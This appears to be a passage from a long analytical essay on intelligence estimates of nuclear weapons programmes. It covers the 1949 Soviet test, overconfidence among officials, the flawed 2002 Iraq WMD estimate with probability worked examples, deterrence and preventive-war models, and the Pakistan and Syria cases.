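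Jackson and colleagues praise Houghton for comparing a success with a failure, which few studies of intelligence do, but they reject his explanation. Timothy McDonnell notes that the Alsos teams could question German scientists because Allied armies had captured the scientists' workplaces. No organisation could have sent a team into Soviet laboratories in 1948. Rovner adds that hardly anyone in the government expected a Soviet bomb in 1949, so a central authority would have had no better forecast to pass on. Groves would have been an obvious person to run such an authority, and his forecast of 20 years was much worse than ORE's.

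Several American scientists and diplomats outside the intelligence agencies had a better forecast. In 1945 they predicted that the Soviet Union could test a bomb by 1949. Nancy Gallagher argues that Groves and his allies kept such people out of government because these people favoured international control of atomic energy, which made little sense if the American monopoly was going to last. This explanation is more convincing than Houghton's, but it is incomplete. ORE's own nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the wartime bomb project, and they still put too much trust in the surveys.

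Burr writes that ORE failed to consider what the CIA's spies had learned about the calcium, which would support Houghton. But the June 1947 report suggests a different problem, because the analysts had received the calcium figures and explained them away. Poor sharing did more damage in other cases. After the United States was slow to detect Israel's nuclear weapons programme, an official review in January 1961 recommended more intelligence collection, more sharing between agencies and fuller reporting on why countries might want the bomb. Reviews after India's 1974 and 1998 tests made much the same criticisms.

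### Too many signals, or the wrong expectations

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of how analysts can miss a warning they already have. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack of December 1941. That autumn they decoded a request for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, but Japan was also asking about ships in other ports. Wohlstetter called the useful clues signals and the irrelevant or misleading ones noise. After an attack, anyone can pick out the signals because they know what to look for.

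A shortage of analysts explains much of the failure to foresee India's nuclear tests in 1998, when American agencies had more satellite pictures than their staff could examine. It explains less of the failure to foresee the first Soviet test in 1949. Soviet secrecy left analysts with few clues, and they had noticed the best one. A larger staff at the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates would probably have reached the same answer if it had placed the same faith in the geological surveys.

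Betts was more pessimistic than Wohlstetter. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that failures are inevitable because many of their causes are "unresolvable paradoxes and dilemmas rather than curable pathologies". Every common reform has a drawback. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders get used to alarms and stop reacting. If an office appoints someone to always argue the opposite view, colleagues learn to ignore that person. Merging agencies may reduce confusion, but it can silence the one that disagrees. Betts blames leaders more than analysts, because leaders often hear a correct warning and dismiss it.

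That last point fits surprise attacks better than secret weapons programmes. In 1949 Truman's analysts gave him the wrong date, and in 1998 the CIA did not tell Clinton that a test was coming. The argument about reform is stronger, since the American reviews of 1974 and 1998 found similar faults. Even so, reform may reduce failures without eliminating them.

Miller's figures are the best evidence that agencies can improve. He tested several other explanations for the sharp rise in accuracy by 1960:

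- The United States began launching Corona spy satellites in 1959, but they returned no pictures until August 1960, and they then concentrated on countries other than the European allies and Japan, where the estimates had improved.
- President Kennedy gave the spread of nuclear weapons more attention, but he took office in 1961, after the improvement.
- Analysts did not become vaguer to protect themselves. The share of judgments too vague to mark was slightly higher in the 1950s.

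Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early mistakes. American agencies gave them a way to do so from 1955 by checking how most of their national estimates had turned out. The agencies completed nearly 150 of these studies in about seven years, according to the CIA's *How Good Batting Average*. The timing suggests that the studies contributed to the improvement but does not prove it.

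This evidence is limited because the judgments Miller examined were about intentions, often those of friendly countries such as West Germany and Japan, and a hostile state that hides its work is harder to assess. American analysts were right in 82% of their judgments about Israel and still discovered its programme late. Sherman Kent, who led the board responsible for these estimates, hoped that analysts would soon forecast events with scientific accuracy, but *Beacon and Warning* (2018) calls his office's predictive record "decidedly mixed".

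### How sure officials are

An analyst who is wrong but unsure may keep looking. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested whether national security officials are as sure as they should be. He surveyed 1,894 officers and civilians at four military colleges, who came from more than 40 NATO member and partner countries. Each official estimated the chances that 30–40 statements were true, making 63,130 judgments in total. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

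The participants were much too confident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. This overconfidence appeared in all 19 groups and was at least as strong for forecasts as for facts. Only 68% of the statements they called "almost certain" were true, so using words instead of numbers did not solve the problem.

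Friedman scored the officials with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)². Here p is the probability a person gave, and x is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. An official who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If such statements are true 57% of the time, the average is:

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354

Answering 57% every time would have scored 0.245, and answering 50% every time, which takes no knowledge, would have scored 0.250 (lower is better). The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

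The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they read. Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%.

If weapons analysts share the habit of favouring whichever possibility they are asked about, the wording of a question could lead them to overestimate or underestimate a threat. An analyst asked whether a country is building a bomb would lean towards yes, but so would one asked whether its scientists will need until 1953 to finish it. Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities at once.

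Friedman also tested a remedy by having a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, where lower is better. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution, and the trained group would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. Each official took the survey only once, so Friedman could not tell whether the effect lasts.

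The survey measured quick personal judgments, while a national estimate goes through weeks of argument and review, which may reduce overconfidence. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not confident enough. But review can also make a shared mistake harder to correct, as it seems to have done when several American agencies agreed on mid-1953 and kept repeating it for more than a year.

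## What finding nothing proves: Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. UN inspectors returned to Iraq the next month and found no stockpiles and no active programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. A team with access to the whole country then searched for 16 months and also found no stockpiles or active programme.

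The inspectors found nothing, which should have lowered suspicion before the war. How much it should have fallen depends on how strong it was to begin with and how good the search was.

### How much an empty search should count

Let p be the probability, before a search, that a programme exists, and d the detection probability, the chance that the search would find a programme if there were one. Imagine 100 equally suspicious countries, with p = 0.5 and d = 0.8. Fifty of them have programmes, and the search finds 40. It finds nothing in the other ten, and nothing in the 50 innocent countries. A country where the search found nothing therefore has a programme in 10 cases out of 60, or 17%. The general formula is:

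p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The top line is the share of all countries that have a programme the search missed. The bottom line is the share where the search found nothing, whether or not there was a programme. If d is only 0.2, the search misses 40 of the 50 programmes, and the answer is 40 out of 90, or 44%.

| Suspicion before the search | After an empty search, d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
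| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 64% |

Two people can reason correctly from the same search that found nothing and still disagree, because they started with different levels of suspicion. But neither should end up more suspicious than before. The formula never gives a result above p, and it gives exactly p only when the search had no chance of finding anything or p was already 0% or 100%.

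A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Suppose it also has a detection probability of 0.8, and its failures are independent of the first search's. It then finds eight of the ten remaining programmes, and the probability falls from 17% to 4%. But if the first team missed those ten because they were in buildings it could not enter, and the second team cannot enter them either, it misses the same ten. The probability then stays at 17% however often the inspectors return. The IAEA's twice-yearly visits to Tuwaitha before 1991 had this weakness.

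How much an alarm proves also depends on how common programmes are among the suspects. Suppose 5% of suspects have programmes, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the innocent. Among 1,000 suspects, the test flags 45 of the 50 with programmes and 95 of the 950 without, so only about a third of its 140 alarms are real. If half the suspects had programmes, 90% of the same test's alarms would be real.

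### Why suspicion of Iraq was high

American analysts had good reason to start from a high p. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war. During 2002 they worried that they might be "facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991", according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005.

Iraq had also made its innocence very hard to prove. In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a talk at Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described how Iraqi scientists advised their leaders in 1991 to declare everything. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and had Iraq declare only what he thought outsiders already knew. Iraq then secretly burned, blew up or buried thousands of undeclared weapons without inspectors present, so nobody could later establish how many there had been.

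Iraq hid its biological weapons longest. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced large quantities of biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan after a family feud, and he soon talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. He told them about missile warheads filled with biological agents, the 1990 crash plan to build a bomb from reactor fuel, and a secret purchasing network in Europe.

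Iraqi officials did not know how much Kamel would reveal, so they decided to disclose material first. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025), they packed hidden documents, microfiches and computer disks into boxes and locked them in a henhouse on a chicken farm that Kamel owned. On 18 August a security officer hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. Putting the boxes in the henhouse was a crude way to blame everything on Kamel, but the documents were real. In 2004 the CIA concluded that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean, and that its major concealment operations had ended in 1995.

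At the time, however, the documents made American officials surer that Iraq was good at hiding things. They showed a larger effort to put biological agents into bombs and missiles than inspectors had suspected, and they proved that Iraq had been lying for four years. Dick Cheney, the vice-president, later cited the episode as a reminder that defectors often reveal more than inspections do. He had a point, but Kamel's main revelations concerned weapons work from before the 1991 war.

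The chance of detecting a weapons programme fell sharply when the inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. American agencies had relied heavily on what the inspectors learned, and were left with satellite pictures, fragmentary information about purchases, and informants who no longer lived in Iraq. The CIA had no source inside the country working on these weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. At the end of 2000 the agencies still saw no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Because they could detect so little, this was weak evidence of innocence, and they were right not to relax much.

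### The estimate of October 2002

By the autumn of 2002, all but one of the American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. They gave this view in a National Intelligence Estimate, which combines the judgments of all the agencies.

The change began in March 2001, when the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. They obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. CIA analysts thought Iraq would make centrifuge rotors from the tubes. The Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, replied that this was possible but that the tubes suited a rocket much better. Iraq already had an 81 mm rocket made from tubes of the same size and material, and had declared it to inspectors in 1996. But the army's experts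 on conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, and their support made the CIA more confident.

Everyone agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them in one. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable "cover story". The CIA also asked contractors for an analysis, but they saw only what the agency gave them and finished in a day, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

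Analysts also found it suspicious that Iraq bought equipment through front companies, since they saw no reason to hide an innocent purchase. Colleagues who followed Iraq's trade knew that the UN was slow to approve imports and often refused harmless ones, and that secret deals made it easier for officials to take a cut. For these reasons, Iraq bought plainly civilian goods in the same way. A large share of its innocent purchases were therefore secret, so secrecy did little to distinguish them from any guilty ones.

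The uranium claim came from a foreign intelligence service, which reported that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. The reporting was based on forged documents, and the agencies withdrew it some months after the estimate. The analysts had left the claim out of their key judgments, and only the Energy Department gave it much weight. It mainly affected the public case for war, after President Bush repeated a version of it in his January 2003 State of the Union address.

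Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi émigré, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American intelligence officers never had direct access to him. The Defense Department passed on his reports without checking him properly, and CIA analysts trusted them partly because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Serious doubts about him emerged after the estimate came out, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, while he was trying to remove weak material from his February 2003 speech to the Security Council. Powell also used information from another source. The Defense Intelligence Agency had identified that source as a fabricator almost a year earlier but had not recalled his report.

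Repetition made this evidence look stronger than it was. The WMD Commission found that the president's daily intelligence briefing carried item after item on the same subject, which seemed to confirm the claims even when every item came from the same source. This is the blind-spot problem in reverse. More reports from Curveball added little evidence that Iraq had weapons, just as more visits to the wrong building add little evidence that a country has none.

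### The inspectors return

The Security Council passed Resolution 1441 in November 2002, and inspectors returned to Iraq that month. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled nuclear inspections. The inspectors could check some of the estimate's claims directly. American analysts had named a vaccine institute at Amiriyah as a place where Iraq could make biological agents, but inspectors found no sign of such work there. The IAEA investigated the tubes and found that everything it saw in Iraq fitted the rocket explanation.

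On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that the Niger documents were not authentic. Blix was more guarded. He had found no stockpiles, but Iraq still could not account for many of its old weapons, and he thought settling the remaining questions would take months. The estimate had been right that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the 150 km range limit. The Al Samoud II could fly about 30 km beyond it, and Iraq had begun to destroy these missiles.

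Judging by probability alone, an analyst who firmly believed that Iraq had banned weapons could have kept believing it after the inspectors found nothing. Someone who was 90% sure in November that Iraq had a nuclear programme, and who thought the inspectors had an even chance of finding it if it existed, should still have been 82% sure afterwards. For a few vials of bacteria, which inspectors could easily miss, the figure would have barely changed.

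But as well as searching and finding nothing, the inspectors had tested the particular evidence that had made the agencies so sure. If the tubes were for rockets, the agencies had lost what they had called "compelling evidence" and should have returned to something like their view in 2000, when they suspected Iraq but saw no firm sign of a new programme. Instead, the CIA rejected the IAEA's analysis and suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. Analysts also discounted the findings at Amiriyah, on the grounds that the inspectors were inexperienced.

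### What the Survey Group found

After the invasion the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, which worked from May 2003 to September 2004. It could go anywhere in occupied Iraq, read captured files and question officials who no longer had to fear Saddam. David Kay, the former inspector who had found Iraq's bomb documents in 1991, led the group at first. According to the Acronym Institute, his interim report in October 2003 described a secret network of laboratories but no weapons. Kay resigned in January 2004, and Charles Duelfer, another former inspector, took over.

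Duelfer's final report, which opens with a chapter called *Regime Strategic Intent*, set out these conclusions:

| | What the Survey Group concluded | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq ended its programme in 1991, and its ability to restart one then decayed | Whether some later research would have served a new programme |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and did not resume production; searchers found a few old, abandoned shells | The purpose of some experimental shells; the group could not examine every munitions store |
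| Biological | Iraq probably destroyed its weapons in 1991–92 and abandoned the programme around 1995–96 | The fate of up to 25 bombs and the exact quantity of agent; one official had kept seed stocks until 2003 |
| Missiles | Iraq built missiles beyond the legal range and had designs for ranges of 400–1,000 km | Whether the longer-range missiles were for unconventional weapons |

The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to recover these weapons once sanctions ended, with Iran mainly in mind. The evidence for this is weaker. The group found no written plan and no staff working on one, and relied largely on what his aides said they had understood from him. The aides were prisoners with reason to please their questioners or protect themselves. Still, several of them knew him well, and Iraq had made an effort to keep its former weapons scientists employed.

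This search also found no stockpiles, and that result should count for much more than the inspections before the war because the search was much more likely to detect any that existed. But looters or Iraqi officials had cleared some sites before the group arrived. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told the Senate he could not rule out that Iraq had moved material abroad, but he did not believe that any stocks remained. Iraq's own recordings also suggest that it had no stockpiles. In a private meeting in 1998, Saddam assured his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

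### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

Iraq's behaviour looks strange if it had nothing to hide. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that its leaders had two bad choices. Denying everything would prolong sanctions, while admitting more would prove that they had lied before, reopen questions the inspectors had closed, and probably keep the sanctions in place anyway. The partial admission of July 1995 was a compromise between the two. Kamel had warned that confessing fully to the biological programme would mean reopening every other file, because Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its chemical declarations.

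The leaders also had trouble getting their staff to obey. Braut-Hegghammer found that in early 2003 a senior Iraqi official spent hours pleading with his subordinates to cooperate with the inspectors, and some still did not. Scientists hid documents at home, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he told them Iraq had no banned weapons.

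Iraq could therefore raise suspicion even when it was trying to avoid it. As the inspectors returned in late 2002, officials ordered staff not to mention nerve gas in any message. Iraq had none, and the officials wanted to avoid misunderstandings, but an outsider who heard about the order would naturally suspect a cover-up. When Iraq compiled its long declaration in December 2002, officials removed some historical details that Iraq had given before, because they feared that anything ambiguous would help the case for war. Critics then complained that the declaration was incomplete.

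Suppose there is an even chance that a country has a weapons programme, and that a country with one obstructs inspectors 90% of the time. Obstruction then raises the probability of guilt to 82% if innocent countries obstruct only 20% of the time, but to only 53% if innocent countries with an embarrassing past obstruct 80% of the time. American analysts mostly treated Iraq as the first case. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that the second was closer to the truth, at least after 1995.

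Another explanation, which many people accepted after the war, is that Saddam had kept up the doubt on purpose to frighten Iran and his enemies at home. Pauly found no new support for this in the Iraqi records. He accepts much of Braut-Hegghammer's account but thinks it puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its weapons, and in October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. Iraq then had little to gain from openness, and Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with or without inspectors.

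Pauly concedes that his argument does not explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had even less reason to expect a reward. The most likely reason seems to be fear of invasion. By then, though, Iraq had little left to show inspectors except its buildings, because it had secretly destroyed the weapons 11 years earlier.

### Poor evidence or circular reasoning?

Defenders of the analysts argue that they reasoned sensibly from bad information. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had lied about its programmes and had thrown out inspectors. Other countries' intelligence services reached similar conclusions. Only a few of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm, so even a well-placed spy might not have learned of them. Both American inquiries accepted part of this defence. The WMD Commission did not fault the agencies for suspecting that Iraq had kept weapons,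 and the Senate committee called the suspicion reasonable.

Both inquiries nevertheless found serious faults in how the analysts handled the evidence. The WMD Commission (2005) told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments. The Senate committee, whose staff tried to set aside what they had learned since the war, found that most of the key judgments went beyond the evidence. The analysts had written that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons when they only believed it did. They also assumed that informants who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant, and treated those who confirmed them as valuable. The agencies told their spies to find out where the weapons were, but never whether there were any. Nobody used the agencies' standard methods for challenging a shared assumption, such as appointing a team to argue the opposite case.

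The analysts' clearest fault was how they treated missing evidence. They wrote that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was so good at hiding them. There is a sound version of this argument. Suppose that out of 200 suspects, 50 have a well-hidden programme, 50 have a badly hidden one and 100 have none. A search finds 45 of the badly hidden programmes but only five of the well-hidden ones. Among the 150 suspects where it found nothing, the share with a well-hidden programme has risen from 25% to 30%, but the share with any programme at all has fallen from 50% to 33%. The analysts could fairly have concluded that any programme in Iraq must be well hidden, but not that the lack of evidence was a sign of a programme larger than they could see.

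The analysts' starting point is therefore much easier to defend than what they did next. Colleagues with the same evidence did better. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, though it still thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency to dissent on that larger question, saw at most a limited effort. Even the best American judgment was thus a little too suspicious. An honest estimate in 2002 would also have been wrong, though much less wrong than the actual one. It would probably have been that Iraq might well have some old chemical or biological weapons and that there was little evidence of a nuclear programme.

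British analysts were more careful about the tubes, noting that no definite intelligence connected them with a nuclear programme, but their government was less careful in public. According to Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, a draft of the government's September 2002 dossier claimed that intelligence showed Iraq had "continued to produce chemical and biological agents". The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by Lord Butler's committee, concluded that the dossier put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear, but found no deliberate distortion. In 2016, the Iraq Inquiry judged that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

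### Did politicians bend the estimate?

The Senate committee and the WMD Commission both looked for signs that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and neither found any. All the analysts the commission interviewed denied that it had. An analyst might not want to admit giving way, or might not have noticed, but the dates support their denials on the most important point, because the CIA had adopted its view of the tubes in 2001, well before the administration began making its public case for war.

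The inquiries had narrower remits than their verdicts suggest. The commission had no authority to study how politicians used the intelligence. The Senate committee postponed examining whether officials' public statements matched the evidence, and the White House refused to show it the president's daily briefings. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that without knowing whether the White House had pressured the agencies, nobody could tell whether the commission's advice to push them harder was a remedy or part of the problem. An earlier Carnegie study had contrasted the agencies' generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear work before 2002 with their later assessments, and treated the shift as a hint, but not proof, of undue influence.

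Pressure can also influence analysts without anyone giving an order. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics blamed the agencies for failing to connect clues, and the Senate committee thought this criticism had probably strengthened the agencies' bias. An analyst in 2002 could expect far more trouble for missing an Iraqi weapon than for reporting one that did not exist. That would push estimates in the same direction as political pressure, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart.

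The estimate may also have mattered little to the decision to invade. Cirincione (2006) reports that Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments on Iraq, wrote that no policymaker in the administration asked him for one until a year into the war. In April 2002, six months before the estimate existed, Bush told an interviewer he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. Historians still disagree about why. According to Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, one school believes the administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links with terrorists, while another thinks it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. If the second school is right, a more careful estimate might have made the war harder to sell without changing Bush's mind. Even if the first is right, he had decided to remove Saddam before the inspectors could report anything.

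## From warning to response

Lead time is the time between a programme's detection and the moment it crosses the capability threshold. Suppose a state needs three years to build a secret enrichment plant and make enough uranium for a bomb, and a spy reports the plant after two. The lead time is one year. If other governments spend four months confirming the report and three more agreeing what to do, they have five months left. That is too short for most sanctions to work but long enough to plan an air raid, so a late warning tends to favour the most violent response.

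Actual lead times have varied widely. An exile group exposed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, and Iran still had no bomb more than twenty years later. Iraq's 1990 plan to seize reactor fuel could have left no lead time at all. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, quotes a colleague's verdict that inspections before 1991 could do little more than notice such a "smash and grab" within six months, the deadline Iraq's leaders had given their scientists.

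### When the risk of getting caught deters

A good chance of early detection may persuade a state not to start. Let G be what the state gains if it finishes the weapon undetected, P what it loses if others catch it in time and punish it, and q the chance that they catch it in time. On average it gains (1 − q)G and loses qP, so it does better not to try when:

q > G / (G + P)

If the weapon is worth 10 to the state and it would lose 30 from the punishment, others need a 25% chance of catching it to deter it, which is 10/(10 + 30). If it would lose only 10 from the punishment, they need a 50% chance. If it would lose only the weapon if caught, P is zero and even near-certain detection will not deter it.

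Now suppose the state doubts that anyone will act. Let r be the chance that punishment follows detection, and assume that if nobody acts the state finishes the weapon anyway. It is then deterred only if q is greater than G / (r(G + P)). With the same values of 10 and 30:

| Chance that others punish the state once they catch it | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 75% | 33% |
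| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | Not even 100% is enough |

Better satellites and more inspectors raise q but do not change r. At the bottom of the table, spending money on detection adds no deterrence.

The formula also assumes that an honest state escapes punishment. Iraq in the late 1990s expected sanctions whether or not it cooperated, and a state in that position loses little by cheating. Leaders also act on their own estimate of q, so a ruler who overestimates his secrecy may go ahead when the real odds are against him.

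### When suspicion leads to war

The harshest punishment is a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, argue that uncertainty makes such wars possible. If the stronger state could see everything its rival did, it could threaten to attack as soon as a weapons programme began. The rival would know that a programme could not succeed and would not start one, so there would be no war. In reality, a rival may hope to build weapons undetected. The stronger state knows this and cannot be sure of detecting a programme in time, so it may attack a country that has none.

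In a simplified version of the choice, a rival's bomb would do harm H, a war would do harm C and reliably prevent the bomb, and s is the chance that the rival is building one. War looks worthwhile when sH is greater than C, or s is greater than C/H. If war would do a tenth as much harm as the bomb, any suspicion above 10% is enough. Debs and Monteiro use this kind of comparison to explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a programme. North Korea could have inflicted terrible damage with conventional weapons, so C was much higher. They also think the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders both more afraid of an Iraqi bomb and less confident of spotting one in time.

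The argument assumes that weapons take time to build, that war removes the threat, and that leaders weigh the consequences sensibly. David Lake, who studies bargaining and war, objected in the same exchange that it does not fit Iraq. Everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons, he argued, so uncertainty could not explain the decision to go to war. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were unsure and, above all, could not be sure of detecting a future attempt. Their point about future attempts is the stronger one, because no inspection in early 2003 could have shown what Iraq would do in 2008.

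Lake also pointed out that the administration ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. In the simplified version, if officials put C at 10 and H at 100 but the occupation raises C to 60, they attack at 10% suspicion when they should require 60%. Washington Monthly published a related objection that fear of a bomb might explain strikes on a few sites, but not a plan to occupy the whole country. Scholars who have since read Iraqi records have found little support for Lake's third point, that Saddam kept up the doubt to frighten Iran and his enemies at home.

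Another critic, Spaniel, argued that imperfect information cannot explain the war because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before it began. A government that mainly wanted more information would have had reason to explore the offer. On balance, Debs and Monteiro explain fairly well why the United States chose Iraq over North Korea, but much less well why it refused to wait a few more months.

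*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) adds the passage of time. In its model, one state works towards a bomb in stages, while an observing state gets only occasional news of its progress. If the observer prefers war to living with a nuclear-armed rival, it waits during the early stage and attacks if it learns that the rival has reached the late one. Without news, it has to guess which stage the rival has reached.

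Suppose the rival has a 30% chance each year of completing the early stage. The table gives the chance that it has reached the late stage, given that the observer has had no news and no bomb has appeared.

| Years without news | Late stage is hard (10% chance of success a year) | Late stage is easy (50% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% |
| 5 | 77% | 38% |
| 10 | 94% | 42% |

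If the late stage is easy, a rival that had reached it would probably have tested a bomb by now, so the observer's estimate of the chance that the rival is there never rises above 43%. If the late stage is hard, the rival could be stuck there for years, and the observer may eventually attack without any new evidence. Sometimes the rival will turn out to have still been stuck in the early stage, in which case Bas and Coe call the war "mistaken".

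Suspicion can grow in this model because the observer knows that the rival is trying to develop a weapon and is unsure only how far it has got. The model therefore does not describe Iraq in 2003, which had no programme. In the model, an attack also ends the problem, but Iraq's secret enrichment programme grew after the raid on Osirak, and the 2025 strikes on Iran left inspectors unable to find its uranium.

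The historical evidence for the model is suggestive but thin. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe studied 219 cases. A preventive attack followed about 6% of the time when estimates put the bomb less than four years away, and 1.9% of the time when they put it further off. Governments almost always held back, even when they thought a bomb was near, and at those rates there were at most about 13 attacks in total.

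Bas and Coe also conclude that better intelligence can make a successful programme more likely. An observer that learns its rival is making little progress may relax, and the rival may then advance faster than anyone expected. But good intelligence also prevents some mistaken wars, so this finding is a poor argument for collecting less of it.

### Pakistan: watched and tolerated

The United States followed Pakistan's programme for two decades before the tests of 1998. President Carter tried to stop it and failed. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) records Pakistani officials insisting on an "unfettered right" to do as they wished. Allies gave uneven help. Britain banned exports of inverters, which control the power supply to centrifuges, and asked others to do the same, but West Germany insisted its safeguards were already adequate,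 according to DefenceTalk.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed American priorities, because Pakistan became the main route for arms to the Afghan resistance. In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to meet secretly with Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Walters told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's attempts to buy weapons technology. Zia said he knew nothing about them. In a message quoted by the newspaper Dawn, Walters reported that Zia was either ignorant or "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met".

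In late 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia that enrichment above 5% would be unacceptable. This was a generous limit, since most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 5%. Pakistan exceeded the limit, and by 1986 intelligence reports put its enrichment at 93.5%, but the United States continued to provide aid.

*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) documents the argument inside the US government over whether to enforce its red lines. It also cites an official at the American arms control agency who suspected that the State Department, for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan, had influenced the trial of Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani accused of nuclear smuggling.

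Reagan exempted Pakistan from a law requiring sanctions, and the United States cut off aid only in 1990, soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. By then Pakistan had little left to give up. In the deterrence condition, q was close to 100% and r was very low. Zia could reasonably expect the aid to continue as long as the Afghan war did.

Documents described in Asia News Network's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* suggest that Washington decided that driving the Soviet Union out of Kabul mattered more than stopping Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union did withdraw. But the officials who made this choice had considered the risk of one more nuclear-armed state, and did not foresee that Pakistan's leading centrifuge expert would sell the technology to others.

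### Syria: found late and bombed

Syria got much further than Libya before anyone was sure what it was building. In about 2001 it began work, with North Korean help, on a reactor at Al Kibar in its eastern desert. American analysts noticed a large building there by about 2005 but could not tell what it was for. Syria had put walls and a roof around the reactor to hide its shape, run the cooling-water pipes underground and left out the usual air defences, as Iraq had at Tarmiya.

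In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the Americans photographs, taken inside the building, of a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. American analysts thought it would be able to run within months. Making enough plutonium for a bomb would have taken longer, but bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material, so Israel wanted to act before it started. That left much less time for an air raid than there was before a bomb could be ready.

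Israel asked President Bush to bomb the reactor, and he refused. The CIA was very confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a bomb. After the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons, Bush did not want to attack on that basis. He proposed to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007.

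Bas and Coe's model fits this case well, since Israel attacked as soon as it learned that the programme had reached a late stage. The CIA's doubts were reasonable but probably too cautious. The reactor was badly suited to generating electricity and had no visible power lines, and Syria had hidden it from inspectors.

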